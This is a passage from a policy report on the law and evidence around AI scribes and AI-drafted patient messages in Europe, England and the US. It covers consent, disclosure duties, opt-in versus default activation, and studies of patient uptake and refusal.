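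Explicit consent is the obvious exception to use, and Recital 43 implies that it must be separate from any consent to the scribe. Article 9(2)(j) has an exception for scientific research, but it requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned. A supplier could also anonymise the data, since the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. Consultations are hard to anonymise, though, because a voice is recognisable and a patient's story can identify them without a name.

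The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, creates another route that works by default. It will let national bodies grant permits to use health records for research and for training and testing algorithms, starting in March 2029 for most kinds of data. Patients won't have to agree, but they will have a right to opt out. Permit holders may not use the data to refuse people insurance or change their premiums. This would forbid the kind of misuse that Anibal and colleagues simulated, but only for data obtained through the scheme.

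### Confidentiality in England

English doctors owe patients a duty of confidentiality under case law, and a health service has to satisfy both that duty and the GDPR. Confidentiality law accepts implied consent, but the GDPR doesn't accept it for health data. An NHS clinic can therefore rely on consent for confidentiality and on the care exception for data protection in the same consultation. For scribes, NHS England names Articles 6(1)(e) and 9(2)(h) as the most likely grounds under the GDPR and implied consent as the most likely basis under confidentiality law.

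Implied consent covers only uses of their data that patients would reasonably expect. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, about 1.6 million patient records to test an app that alerted doctors to kidney injury. The trust argued that patients had implicitly consented because the app was for their care. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on patient confidentiality, disagreed. She wrote that the records were transferred to test the app, which patients wouldn't have expected. In 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office found that the trust had broken data-protection law.

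A scribe company that wants recordings to improve its software would be in much the same position. The health service would normally need the patient's explicit agreement or approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which allows some uses of confidential information without consent. England's national opt-out also lets patients refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning. It doesn't apply to a scribe that a clinician uses for individual care, so patients who have opted out still have to object in the consulting room if they don't want one used.

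### The duty to disclose an AI

The EU's AI Act adds a separate duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI. Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026, places this duty on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or has one developed and offers it under its own name. A hospital that builds a chatbot for its own use is also a provider. The provider must design the system so that people are told clearly, no later than their first interaction.

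The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list health care among the settings where providers must tell people they are dealing with a chatbot. Providers can skip the notice if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* advises reading this exception narrowly. An assistant like "Jennifer", which an American patient mistook for a member of the clinic's staff, would break the rule in Europe.

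The Commission excludes transcription tools, including the recording function of an AI scribe, because the patient doesn't converse with them. It also excludes replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent, if the patient is mainly corresponding with that person. It isn't enough that someone could step in. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but regulators are likely to follow them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

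Article 50 requires that patients be informed, but it doesn't require that they be given a choice. A provider that labels its assistant complies even if the patient cannot reach a human, and the label doesn't make the data processing lawful under the GDPR. The AI Act also obliges organisations that use high-risk systems to tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. That would cover software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, but the EU has postponed the rules until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

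### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They aren't law. The national governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position. That may take some time, since *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the changes as planned.

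ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes two proposals that matter for patients' data. A new Article 88c would confirm that organisations can develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interests, and a new Article 9(2)(k) would allow them to process sensitive data, including health data, that end up in AI training sets.

Max Schrems, noyb's founder, calls the governments' version "a digital expropriation of Europeans". In *AI*, noyb argues that this version would make almost any use of personal data lawful as long as it happened in the context of AI. The governments added references to the right to object and to organisations' existing duties, but noyb points out that these would apply anyway.

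noyb's description goes too far for health data if the Article 9 exception stays narrow. Legitimate interest is a legal ground under Article 6, and having it does not lift the ban in Article 9. Under the Commission's proposal, developers would have to try to keep sensitive data out of their training sets and remove any they found, unless this took disproportionate effort. A chatbot company that had scraped some medical posts from the web could use this exception, but a company that deliberately trained on recorded consultations could hardly claim to have tried to avoid health data.

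The final text may be less clear. White reports that the governments' version allows training AI models on sensitive data, with new safeguards. According to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EU's data-protection authorities asked in February for clarity on how far an exception for incidental or leftover sensitive data would extend. They also saw no need to write legitimate interests into the law as a ground for training AI. Until the EU agrees on a text, a hospital should plan on the present rules.

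### Why American federal law rarely asks

American health-privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) cover most health care providers, health insurers and the companies that handle data for them. Under HIPAA's Privacy Rule, a hospital does not need patients' permission to use their information for treatment, payment and *health care operations*, which include running the hospital and improving its quality. Transcribing a visit and drafting a reply to a patient both fit easily within these uses.

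The first version of the Privacy Rule, published in 2000, required most providers to get a patient's written consent before using information even for treatment. Pharmacists objected that they couldn't prepare a phoned-in prescription until the patient had come in to sign a form, and hospitals feared that they couldn't book procedures for referred patients. In 2002, before most providers had to comply, the government made consent optional. Providers must instead give patients a notice of their privacy practices and try to get a signature confirming receipt.

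This history supports part of the case for default activation, because it shows that a blanket consent rule can delay ordinary care. It applies less well to AI, because a doctor can write a note without an AI scribe, whereas a pharmacist has to know what a prescription is to fill it.

Patients may ask a hospital to restrict how it uses their information, but the hospital can usually decline. The main exception is a request not to tell an insurer about care the patient has paid for in full. HIPAA therefore lets a hospital refuse a patient who writes "please don't put my messages through AI."

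The hospital must sign a *business associate agreement* with any supplier that handles patient information on its behalf. The agreement sets out what the supplier may do with the data and requires the supplier to protect the data, report breaches and bind its subcontractors to the same terms. When the contract ends, the supplier must return or destroy the data if feasible. Having identifiable records doesn't in itself entitle the supplier to use them to build products for other customers. Research on identifiable data needs the patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

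The agreement may, however, let the supplier remove identifying details and keep the rest. HIPAA does not apply to de-identified data, so the supplier can train on them without telling patients. One approved method removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and voice prints. In the other, an expert certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. A transcript is easier to de-identify than a recording, because the patient's voice is an identifier. Patients therefore cannot tell from a hospital's assurance of HIPAA compliance whether a company is training AI on their words.

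Federal rules are stricter for records from programmes that treat addiction. These programmes generally need written consent before they disclose a patient's records, though they can share them with their contractors under a written agreement. Since February 2026, they have had to follow revised rules that let a single consent cover all future disclosures for treatment, payment and operations.

### Where states add more

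California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each communication must include clear instructions for reaching a human and a disclaimer that AI generated it. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills don't need the disclaimer.

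AB 3030 exempts any communication that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. The argument is that a checked draft is the clinician's own work. The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to have people check what the model writes. But the law doesn't define how thorough the review must be. A doctor who glances at a draft and presses send may qualify for the exemption just like one who compares it with the record, and the patient can't tell how carefully the draft was checked.

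Illinois has much stricter rules for mental health. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, even if the client wants it to. They may use AI to prepare notes, but before it records or transcribes a session, they must tell the client in writing that they will use it and why, and obtain consent.

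The Illinois definition of consent is unusually exact. The client must give specific, informed agreement in writing through a clear, affirmative act, and must be able to revoke it. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count if the text about AI is mixed with unrelated information. Hovering over, muting, pausing or closing digital content doesn't count either, nor does agreement obtained by deception. A client who says "sure" when a therapist asks about using an AI scribe hasn't consented under this law, though the same answer would be more than enough for a hospital elsewhere that follows HIPAA.

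Two more state laws took effect on 1 January 2026. California's AB 489 bars AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed professional is providing the care. Texas's HB 149, a broader AI law, requires providers to disclose any AI used in a patient's care by the day the care begins, except in an emergency. The disclosure can be a link to a web page, so a provider may comply without the patient reading anything. Neither law requires consent. State laws on recording conversations sometimes do, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

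### The rules in three cases

The table applies these rules to an insurer's assistant, a scribe and drafted replies.

| | Alan's assistant Mo in France | Scribe in an English NHS clinic | Drafted replies in a Californian hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for using the data | Explicit consent is the safest | Care exception and public task, with implied consent for confidentiality | HIPAA's permission for treatment and operations |
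| Disclosure of the AI | Required by the AI Act and the GDPR | Required by the GDPR and confidentiality law | Not required if a licensed provider reviews the reply |
| Right to stop it | Withdraw consent | Refuse, and the clinician can't use the scribe | None, unless the hospital offers one |
| Training the supplier's product | Separate ground needed | Separate ground needed, usually explicit agreement | Allowed with de-identified data if the contract permits |

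Alan employs doctors who owe professional secrecy, which might help it claim the care exception. But Mo gives no diagnoses or treatment recommendations, and doctors now read only a small part of what it writes, so it would be hard to argue that they are responsible for the processing. Alan asks for consent instead, and members are reasonably free to refuse because they can keep their insurance without using Mo.

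According to the EDPB, people must consent again if the processing changes considerably, and merely continuing to use a website doesn't count as consent. If Mo began to draw on a new source of data, such as claims history, Alan couldn't rely on the original consent, and its terms do require explicit consent for that source. The end of doctors' review of every message matters a great deal to members' safety, but it probably doesn't invalidate their consent under the GDPR, because their data now reach fewer people than before. Data-protection law governs what happens to the data rather than how good the advice is, so it is a poor safeguard against a loss of medical supervision.

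The AI Act does affect one feature of the new design. When Mo sends a member a professional's correction, Alan would need to make clear that the message comes from an AI.

In the English clinic, the doctor may still ask "Is that all right?" before starting the scribe. Asking doesn't turn the arrangement into GDPR consent, provided the clinic doesn't claim that it does. A private clinic would owe the same duty of confidentiality but couldn't normally rely on a public task. If it relied on its contract with the patient, the patient would have no right to object under Article 21 but could still refuse under the duty of confidentiality.

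The Californian hospital has the most freedom. It can run a model on every incoming message, send the reviewed drafts without a label and decline a patient's request to be left out. But if a receptionist without a licence checks a draft about test results and sends it, the exemption doesn't apply and the message needs the disclaimer and the contact instructions. UC San Diego Health labels its drafts even though doctors review them, which goes beyond what AB 3030 requires. A patient at another Californian hospital may get a very similar message, drafted the same way, without a label.

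## How much the default decides who gets AI

Where the law lets a hospital use AI without consent, the hospital must choose between opt-in and default activation. The choice matters most for patients who do nothing, who get the AI only under default activation. *Uptake*, the share of patients who end up with the AI, therefore depends on how many patients respond as well as how many want it.

### Why people stay with the default

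Refusing a default takes effort, and even a little effort deters people. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Chile, which once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards but later required a notarised statement. A patient who has to search a portal for the AI setting faces a milder version of the same obstacle.

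People also read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it, and defaults have less effect on people who distrust that person or organisation. Patients who trust their doctor are therefore likely to leave an AI scribe on if that is the default. Others see the default as the status quo and feel they would lose something by changing it. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, argues that notice can make a new tool seem normal, whereas a request for consent interrupts that process. Australian guidance allows notice through posters in the waiting room, while a checklist from Saskatchewan calls for express written consent.

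Some people never notice that they had a choice, and others notice but have little time to think about it. In a series of experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) found that defaults in favour of acting had more influence when people had to decide quickly. A patient who hears about the AI scribe as the doctor reaches for the phone has a few seconds to decide.

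The best estimate of the overall effect comes from Jachimowicz and colleagues, who pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 people. On average, the default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons where people chose yes or no, the shift was about 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely around that average. The default clearly raised uptake in 46 comparisons, made no clear difference in ten and lowered uptake in two. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults had more effect when the choice was a consumer purchase or when the default looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but most of the variation remained unexplained. The ease of opting out made no detectable difference, possibly because few studies varied it. White and colleagues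 point to defaults that failed in vaccination, organ donation and personal finance.

Researchers also disagree about how far to trust such averages. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reviews a dispute over a 2022 analysis of nudges, a broader group of techniques that includes defaults. The original average was 0.43 standard deviations, but it fell to roughly zero when two teams corrected for unfavourable results that may have gone unpublished. Replication Index objects that both corrections assume a symmetrical spread of effects, and that many nudges work even under those models. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that missing studies had inflated their own average, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. A hospital can reasonably expect a default to raise uptake, but it shouldn't plan on a 27-point increase.

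### Asking patients to share their records

The closest health evidence is about reusing medical records for research. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed this evidence. In 13 opt-in studies, 84% of the 72,418 people approached consented, compared with 96.8% of 2,463 people in the only study that used opt-out alone.

The 13-point difference is a poor measure of what the default does, because three large studies supplied 83% of the people in the opt-in total, and all three asked them directly, by telephone, at a hospital visit or during registration. In the median opt-in study, only 66% agreed, and the studies ranged from 19% to 99%. Agreement was lowest for postal requests, at 57%, compared with 86% for spoken requests and 90% for those that were part of registration or intake. Reminders seem to help. From the counts in the review's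 table, about 61% agreed in the postal studies that sent them and 53% in those that didn't. (The review's text gives 75.5% for the first group, which doesn't match the table.) A question about AI in a patient portal is probably more like a postal request than a conversation at the registration desk.

In the opt-out study, the consent rate depended heavily on how people who didn't reply were counted. Jacobsen and colleagues wrote to patients in Minnesota, asked them to reply whether they agreed or refused, and sent three reminders. About 82% replied, and roughly 3% of everyone approached refused, so around 79% actively agreed. State law at the time treated people who hadn't replied as consenting, which raised the consent rate to 96.8%. Had the law treated them as refusing, the rate would have been about 79%.

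Only one study in the review randomly assigned people to opt-in or opt-out. Berry and colleagues wrote to mothers who had recently given birth at a hospital in South Australia, asking to link the child's vaccination and hospital records to monitor vaccine safety. In the opt-in group, 120 of 564 mothers (21%) agreed. In the opt-out group, 25 of 565 objected, so 95.6% took part. The two groups were alike and received the same request, so the 74-point gap came from mothers who didn't reply.

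The people who agree under opt-in often differ from those who don't. In Berry's opt-in group, mothers with a university education were more than three times as likely to agree as those who had left school by Year 10, and those in the highest income bracket were twice as likely as those in the lowest. Neither education nor income made a detectable difference in the opt-out group. In a New Zealand breast cancer register that used opt-in, 27% of patients aged 80 or over were missing, against 8% of those under 50. Of the missing patients, 13% had metastatic disease, against 3% of those who consented. Staff may never have given some of the missing patients the consent form.

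De Man and colleagues conclude that opt-in tends to leave out people who are poorer, less educated or in worse health, but only two of the studies they reviewed used opt-out, and some opt-in studies found no such differences. Sharing records for research does little for the person who agrees, while patients who want a quicker answer from their doctor have more reason to respond to a question about AI, so a portal prompt might get more responses than Berry's letter. But if the prompt also leaves out older and sicker patients, opt-in would withhold help from some of the people who write to their doctors most.

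### Australia's change of default

Australia switched its national health record, My Health Record, from opt-in to opt-out. The record is an online summary of a person's health information, which patients and the clinicians treating them can read. It began in 2012, and in May 2017 the government announced that everyone would get one unless they opted out. By mid-2018, under the opt-in scheme, about six million people had a record, roughly a quarter of the population. The opt-out period began in July 2018, and the government extended the deadline to 31 January 2019 after a public dispute over privacy and police access. About 9.9% of people opted out, so coverage rose to around 90%.

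The government had tested the change in 2016 in two regions with nearly a million residents, where only 1.9% opted out. Under the same default nationally, five times that share opted out, most likely because people had learned from months of news coverage that they could refuse and why they might want to. A low opt-out rate can therefore mean that patients are content or that few of them know they can object.

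These figures compare one period with another, so they combine the effect of the default with that of the publicity. They also count how many records existed, not how many were used. A year after the deadline, about half of the records were empty. Similarly, a hospital can make a scribe the default for every patient, but the scribe records nobody until a doctor starts it.

### What refusal counts leave out

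Few patients seem to refuse AI scribes. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report that fewer than 0.5% of patients at Kaiser Permanente, one of the largest American health systems, refused when staff gave the standard notice, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. Kaiser Permanente says that doctors in its Northern California medical group used the scribe more than 2.5 million times in the first year.

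Kaiser's 0.5% figure came from an arrangement closer to opt-in, although it looks like a result of default activation. Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* says that clinicians seek the patient's approval before recording. AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* describes the same practice in the pilot, along with a one-page handout and posters. So the 0.5% probably shows how rarely patients say no when their own doctor asks, which may reflect the pressure that New York clinicians described as much as enthusiasm for scribes.

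A refusal rate also leaves out patients who were never asked. Some of the doctors studied by Huang and colleagues, for example, left the scribe off without mentioning it.

Doctors' choices may affect uptake far more than patients' refusals. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 physicians, those given one product used it in 33.5% of their visits, and those given the other used it in 29.5%. The trial randomised physicians to a scribe or to their usual way of working, so it can't show how patients would respond to different consent arrangements. But if patients in the trial refused as rarely as Kaiser's patients did, refusals would explain almost none of the visits without a scribe. Changing the patients' default would then matter much less than whether the doctor remembers to switch the scribe on and thinks it worth using.

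Few refusals also don't mean that few patients would prefer to go without AI. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* reports on a survey of 2,202 Stanford patients, most of them 70 or older, whose clinicians had used a scribe. Asked about a future visit with the same provider, 1,620 wanted the scribe used again and 416 (18.9%) did not, even though the survey couldn't include anyone who had refused it.

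Comparing Kaiser's acceptance rate with Alan's doesn't measure the effect of a default, because both organisations asked first. At least 99.5% of Kaiser's patients accepted, while 72% of the Alan members offered Mo started with it. The difference of about 28 points is close to the average effect that Jachimowicz and colleagues found, but the match is a coincidence. The two groups were also making different choices. Kaiser's patients were accepting help with their doctor's notes, whereas Alan's members were deciding whether to talk to an AI before a doctor. Kaiser's patients answered someone in the same room, while some of Alan's members probably left without answering. Alan also counted only members who had already agreed to data processing and whose questions Mo could handle.

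### Working out the gap

Suppose that, for a single tool and a single group of patients, a share *r* of patients answers a prompt and a share *a* of those who answer says yes. Opt-in uptake is then *r* × *a*. Under default activation, everyone gets the AI except those who object. If the patients who object are exactly those who would have said no to the prompt, uptake is 1 − *r*(1 − *a*). Default activation therefore raises uptake by 1 − *r*, the share of patients who would not have answered the prompt.

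Suppose 1,000 patients are asked whether they accept the AI, and 70% answer. If 81% of those say yes, the share Lizée and colleagues found with Mo, then 567 accept and 133 decline. Opt-in gives the AI to the 567 who accept, while default activation gives it to 867 because it also includes the 300 who didn't answer.

Some of the 133 probably wouldn't object under a default. Declining an offer on the screen takes one tap, but objecting means noticing the AI, finding out how to refuse it and sometimes telling the doctor. The gap widens as fewer of them object:

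| Share of the 133 who object | Uptake under default | Uptake under opt-in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 867 | 567 | 300 |
| Half | 933 | 567 | 366 |
| One in five | 973 | 567 | 406 |
| None | 1,000 | 567 | 433 |

The last row describes default activation without notice, where patients can't object because they don't know AI is being used. It may also describe cases where patients are given notice but don't see it. *Artificial Intelligence Usage by Health Care Providers*, from AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that only 9% of adults aged 50 and over say a provider has ever explained that AI is part of their care.

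The result depends heavily on the assumed value of *r*. Alan's prompt appeared in a live chat, and 421 of the 474 members who saw it answered, so *r* was 0.89. Opening with Mo by default would have added only about 11 points if everyone who declined had also objected. Berry's letter had an *r* of 0.21, and the default added 74 points. Under this formula, the default is therefore almost decisive for a form that patients can ignore, but fairly unimportant for a question they have to deal with on the spot.

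The formula would have predicted a gap of 79 points for Berry's letter. That is too high because the formula assumes that people who ignore an opt-in request would also ignore a chance to object. None of the mothers in the opt-in group wrote back to refuse, since staying silent had the same effect, but 25 mothers in the opt-out group objected. Some people who don't answer an opt-in prompt stay silent because it is the easiest way to refuse.

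Higher uptake is only an improvement if the extra patients want the AI. Suppose the 300 silent patients feel the same as those who answered, so that 243 would want it and 57 wouldn't. Opt-in leaves out the 243 who want it. Default activation includes the 57 who don't, plus about 67 more if only half of the patients who declined when asked would opt out, or about 124 in total. On these numbers, default activation gives more patients what they want. Opt-in is still better for anyone who thinks processing an unwilling patient's words is at least twice as bad as leaving a willing patient with the ordinary service.

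The balance changes if silent patients are more doubtful than those who answer. If only half of the 300 want the AI, opt-in wrongly leaves out 150 people and the default wrongly includes about 217. Opt-in then does better even if both mistakes are equally bad. Much of the disagreement about defaults therefore depends on what silent patients want, which a health service could learn a good deal about by phoning a sample of them.

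### How much data the default exposes

Defaults also determine how many patients' messages a model processes, which can be far more than the number of patients who get anything from it. In the New York audit of drafted replies, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, staff used 19.4% of the drafts and left 80% of messages unanswered. So for every 1,000 messages the model processed, at most 194 patients received any of its text. Use of the drafts rose only from 12% to 20% after staff refined the prompts.

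Opt-in would reduce the number of messages the model reads. If 567 of every 1,000 patients agreed, and each sent one message, the model would read 567 messages instead of 1,000. If the software waited to write a draft until a clinician began a reply, the model would read only the 200 or so messages that get a reply, and patients would never see the change. Clinicians would have to wait a few seconds for each draft instead of finding it ready. A hospital that wants to limit how much patient data it sends to a model should therefore consider when the software runs as well as which patients it asks for consent.

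Under opt-in, the model can still process the conversations of people who never use it. In Alan's trial, Mo assessed all 1,566 conversations that members opened during its operating hours to decide which it could handle, and 340 members went on to talk to it. Members had agreed to this assessment on the consent screen, but the model processed more than four conversations for every one in which a member chose to use it, a ratio not far from New York's.

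### The trial nobody has run

No trial has randomly assigned patients to opt-in or default activation of AI in patient communication. Alan randomised which members got an offer, the scribe trial randomised physicians, and Berry and colleagues randomised the default for something other than AI.

The missing trial would be simple to run in a patient portal. One group would see a button that starts the assistant, and the other would find the assistant already running, with an equally visible button to decline it. Both would read the same explanation and wait equally long for a person if they refused, so that only the default differed. A third group could be required to accept or decline, which would show what patients choose when there is no default.

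Uptake would be the easiest outcome to measure. If true uptake were 57% in one group and 87% in the other, about 45 patients in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The more important outcome is how many patients got an arrangement they didn't want, which researchers could learn only by contacting people afterwards, including those who never responded. The difference here might be small, and detecting one between 10% and 13% would take about 2,400 patients in each group. A trial of that size could also show whether patients who are older, sicker or less fluent in the language are more likely to end up with the wrong arrangement, and whether they wait longer for care.

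A trial of AI scribes would have to randomise whole clinics, because a doctor who asks some patients for consent and only informs others is likely to start doing the same with everyone. The researchers would also need a record of every visit, including those in which the doctor never mentioned the scribe.

Vanderbilt Health is unusually well placed to measure the effect of the default, since it already plans to switch its message assistant from opt-in to on by default. It could switch its clinics a few at a time, in random order, and compare those that had changed with those that hadn't. It would need to set the order before the first clinic changes.

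## Whether patients understand the choice and can refuse

Uptake figures show how many patients accept AI, but not how many knew what they were accepting or felt free to refuse. The most detailed evidence on both comes from Lawrence and colleagues' study of ambient scribes at NYU Langone. About a third of the patients who agreed to a scribe after a brief explanation no longer agreed after a fuller one.

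### One scribe, two explanations

Between March and December 2024, the researchers invited 34 clinicians who had tried a scribe, and 18 took part. They watched these clinicians ask patients for consent and interviewed them right afterwards. They recruited the 103 patients separately, through a commercial research app, by looking for people who remembered a scribe being used during a visit to NYU Langone. Each patient received $30 for an hour-long survey about that visit and some hypothetical situations.

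The survey tested two versions of what a clinician might say. After the brief version, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to the scribe, compared with 57 (55.3%) after the expanded version, which covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. All 103 patients apparently answered both, so at least 27 who had first agreed no longer did.

Many patients' initial consent also conflicted with their other answers. Of the 103 patients, 61 (59.2%) did not want their data shared with the supplier, though a scribe usually can't work without this sharing. Only 42 patients had no such objection, so at least 42 of the 84 who agreed after the brief explanation (50%) did object. Some may have meant only that the supplier shouldn't use their data for its own purposes. If so, their consent was sound as long as the hospital's contract ruled this out, but they had no way of knowing whether it did.

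In deciding whether to consent, 99 patients (96.1%) cared how the audio is used, 99 cared where it goes, and 101 (98.1%) cared who has access to it. It is easy to call a fact important in a survey, so the fall from 84 to 57 is better evidence that these facts matter. Eighty patients also wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. Their clinicians might not have been able to answer these questions, since many were unsure how the product stored or secured its data.

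The exact size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The sample was only 103 English-speaking patients with an average age of 37, and 84 of them had at least a college degree. Chance alone could move the 55.3% by nearly ten points either way. The patients were also answering a survey, with no doctor waiting to start the visit.

The researchers also did not randomly assign patients to one wording or the other. Someone who agrees after reading a short explanation and then reads a longer one may guess that they are expected to reconsider. The longer version added several kinds of information at once, so the results can't show which kind discouraged people.

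Patients elsewhere know little about AI scribes either. For *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed 55 patients in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Six said they understood this kind of AI very well, while 28 chose "not really" or "not at all".

Poor understanding is common across medicine. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed studies of patients consenting to treatment or research and found that their understanding of the basic components of consent was limited. It would be unfair to hold consent to an AI scribe to a higher standard than consent to an operation, but a surgeon is expected to discuss the operation with the patient first, whereas patients may get one sentence about a scribe.

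### Holding back instead of refusing

Patients who dislike a scribe can say less instead of refusing it. Of the New York patients, 65 (63.1%) expected to behave as usual during a routine physical examination with a scribe running. But 36 (35.0%) said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 42 (40.8%) about sexual health and 53 (51.5%) about illicit activity.

These are predictions, and people may talk more freely than they expect once a visit is under way. Some also hide drug use from doctors who take notes by hand. Still, Huang and colleagues interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area, and seven described patients whose openness depended on the scribe. One recalled a patient who agreed to it and later, in a vulnerable moment, asked the doctor to turn it off. The doctor could tell from that request that something was wrong, but a patient who quietly leaves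 out a symptom gives no such signal, and the clinic's records show that the patient consented and contain a note that looks complete.

### What a label does to a drafted reply

Patients react much more mildly to a label on an AI-drafted reply. The Duke University experiment in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* can show the effect of the label itself because the researchers assigned labels at random. Over three weeks in late 2023, 1,455 members of the health system's patient advisory committee rated replies to invented messages about a prescription refill, a drug's side effect and a scan that might show cancer.

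Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote the others. Regardless of who wrote it, each reply had a label crediting a human, a label crediting AI, or no label, so some labels were false.

Respondents rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher than the human ones on a five-point satisfaction scale, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 points compared with no label. Even so, respondents were satisfied in 78% of ratings with an AI label, compared with 81% with no label and 82% with a human label.

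The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had written the reply. Some readers seem to have marked down a doctor's own words because they believed AI had written them. Unlabeled replies scored about the same as replies credited to a human, which suggests that patients assume a person wrote the message unless told otherwise. If so, a hospital that sends AI drafts without a label leaves patients with a mistaken belief, even if it says nothing untrue.

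In a follow-up, 893 of the respondents ranked five possible disclosures. A third put the shortest one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke chose to adopt it. The wording is clear, but it doesn't mention AI and credits the writing to the doctor, so a patient could think "automated tools" meant something like a spell-checker. The Duke team wrote all five statements both to disclose the tools and to make patients comfortable with them, and these aims can conflict.

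The experiment measured satisfaction rather than consent. Respondents could not refuse an AI-drafted reply, the messages were not their own, and most respondents were well educated. Still, the results suggest that hospitals risk little by mentioning AI. The label lowered the share of satisfied ratings by about three percentage points, while the fuller explanation in New York lowered agreement by 26 points. The two outcomes aren't directly comparable, but the New York patients may have been reacting more to the storage of their data and the companies involved than to the AI.

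### When patients want to hear

Patients also need the information early enough to use it. Before introducing an AI scribe, UC Davis Health in California sent a survey to 9,171 primary care patients (Leiserowitz 2025, *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*). Of the 1,893 who completed it, 43% wanted to hear about the scribe when they made the appointment, 32% when they reached the examination room and 15% when they arrived at the clinic. Fifty-seven percent wanted someone to tell them in person, and 45% chose email.

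Any single notice would therefore come at the wrong time for more than half of these patients. The two-step process that Lawrence and colleagues recommend, with information before the visit and a question in the room, would suit most of them. Patients also disagreed about how often they should be asked. Of the 54 fracture clinic patients who answered, 24 wanted to give consent every time a clinician used the AI, 12 at every visit, and 6 once for all future visits, while 12 preferred that nobody use it at all. Thirteen would rather not be told, so even a careful notice will bother some people.

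About 48% of the UC Davis patients expected the scribe to improve their visits, and 19% expected it to make them worse. They had read a short description with a promise that the doctor would review the notes, but no mention of a supplier or data storage. Accuracy was the most common concern in their written comments (39%), well ahead of privacy and security (15%). The New York patients, who had read about storage and companies, had much to say about both. This difference may reflect what each group had read, although the groups also differed in age and location.

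UC Davis emailed the survey only in English, and just a fifth of patients completed it. Of the respondents, 87% were over 50, compared with about 45% of the clinics' patients. Younger people seemed warier, with 20 of the 64 respondents aged 18 to 30 expecting the scribe to harm the visit. At the fracture clinic, older patients were warier, and eight of the 21 aged 60 or over wanted no AI. Both subgroups are small, so a clinic would do better to ask its own patients than to guess from their age.

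### Refusing a doctor

A patient can fully understand the choice and still feel unable to refuse. New York clinicians noticed that few people want to say no to their doctor in person, and they described patients who agreed as a favour. One internist's patients would say, "Anything to help you, Doc." Helping a doctor they like is a good reason to accept a scribe, but these patients were thinking about the doctor's workload and perhaps not about the recording.

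Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (AMA Journal of Ethics), analyse a hypothetical case that shows how a refusal can fail. Before a routine visit with a new doctor, the patient, XY, fills in the forms at home and declines the AI scribe. XY wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some new symptoms, and doesn't want the question recorded. According to the form, declining won't interfere with a normal visit.

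At the clinic, a medical assistant mentions that "most patients consent" and doesn't know how the visit would proceed without the scribe. The doctor says, "I rely on this technology to do my documentation and dictation now," and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY feels awkward, hesitates, and agrees. Later the doctor asks if there are any other questions, and XY says no.

XY had time to think, decided in private and gave a clear written answer, which is most of what reformers of the consent process ask for. The answer was a refusal, and it lasted until two members of staff questioned it. The clinic now has XY's consent on record, but the doctor doesn't know about the drugs or the symptoms. XY would have been better off if the refusal had held, and perhaps no worse off than now if nobody had asked.

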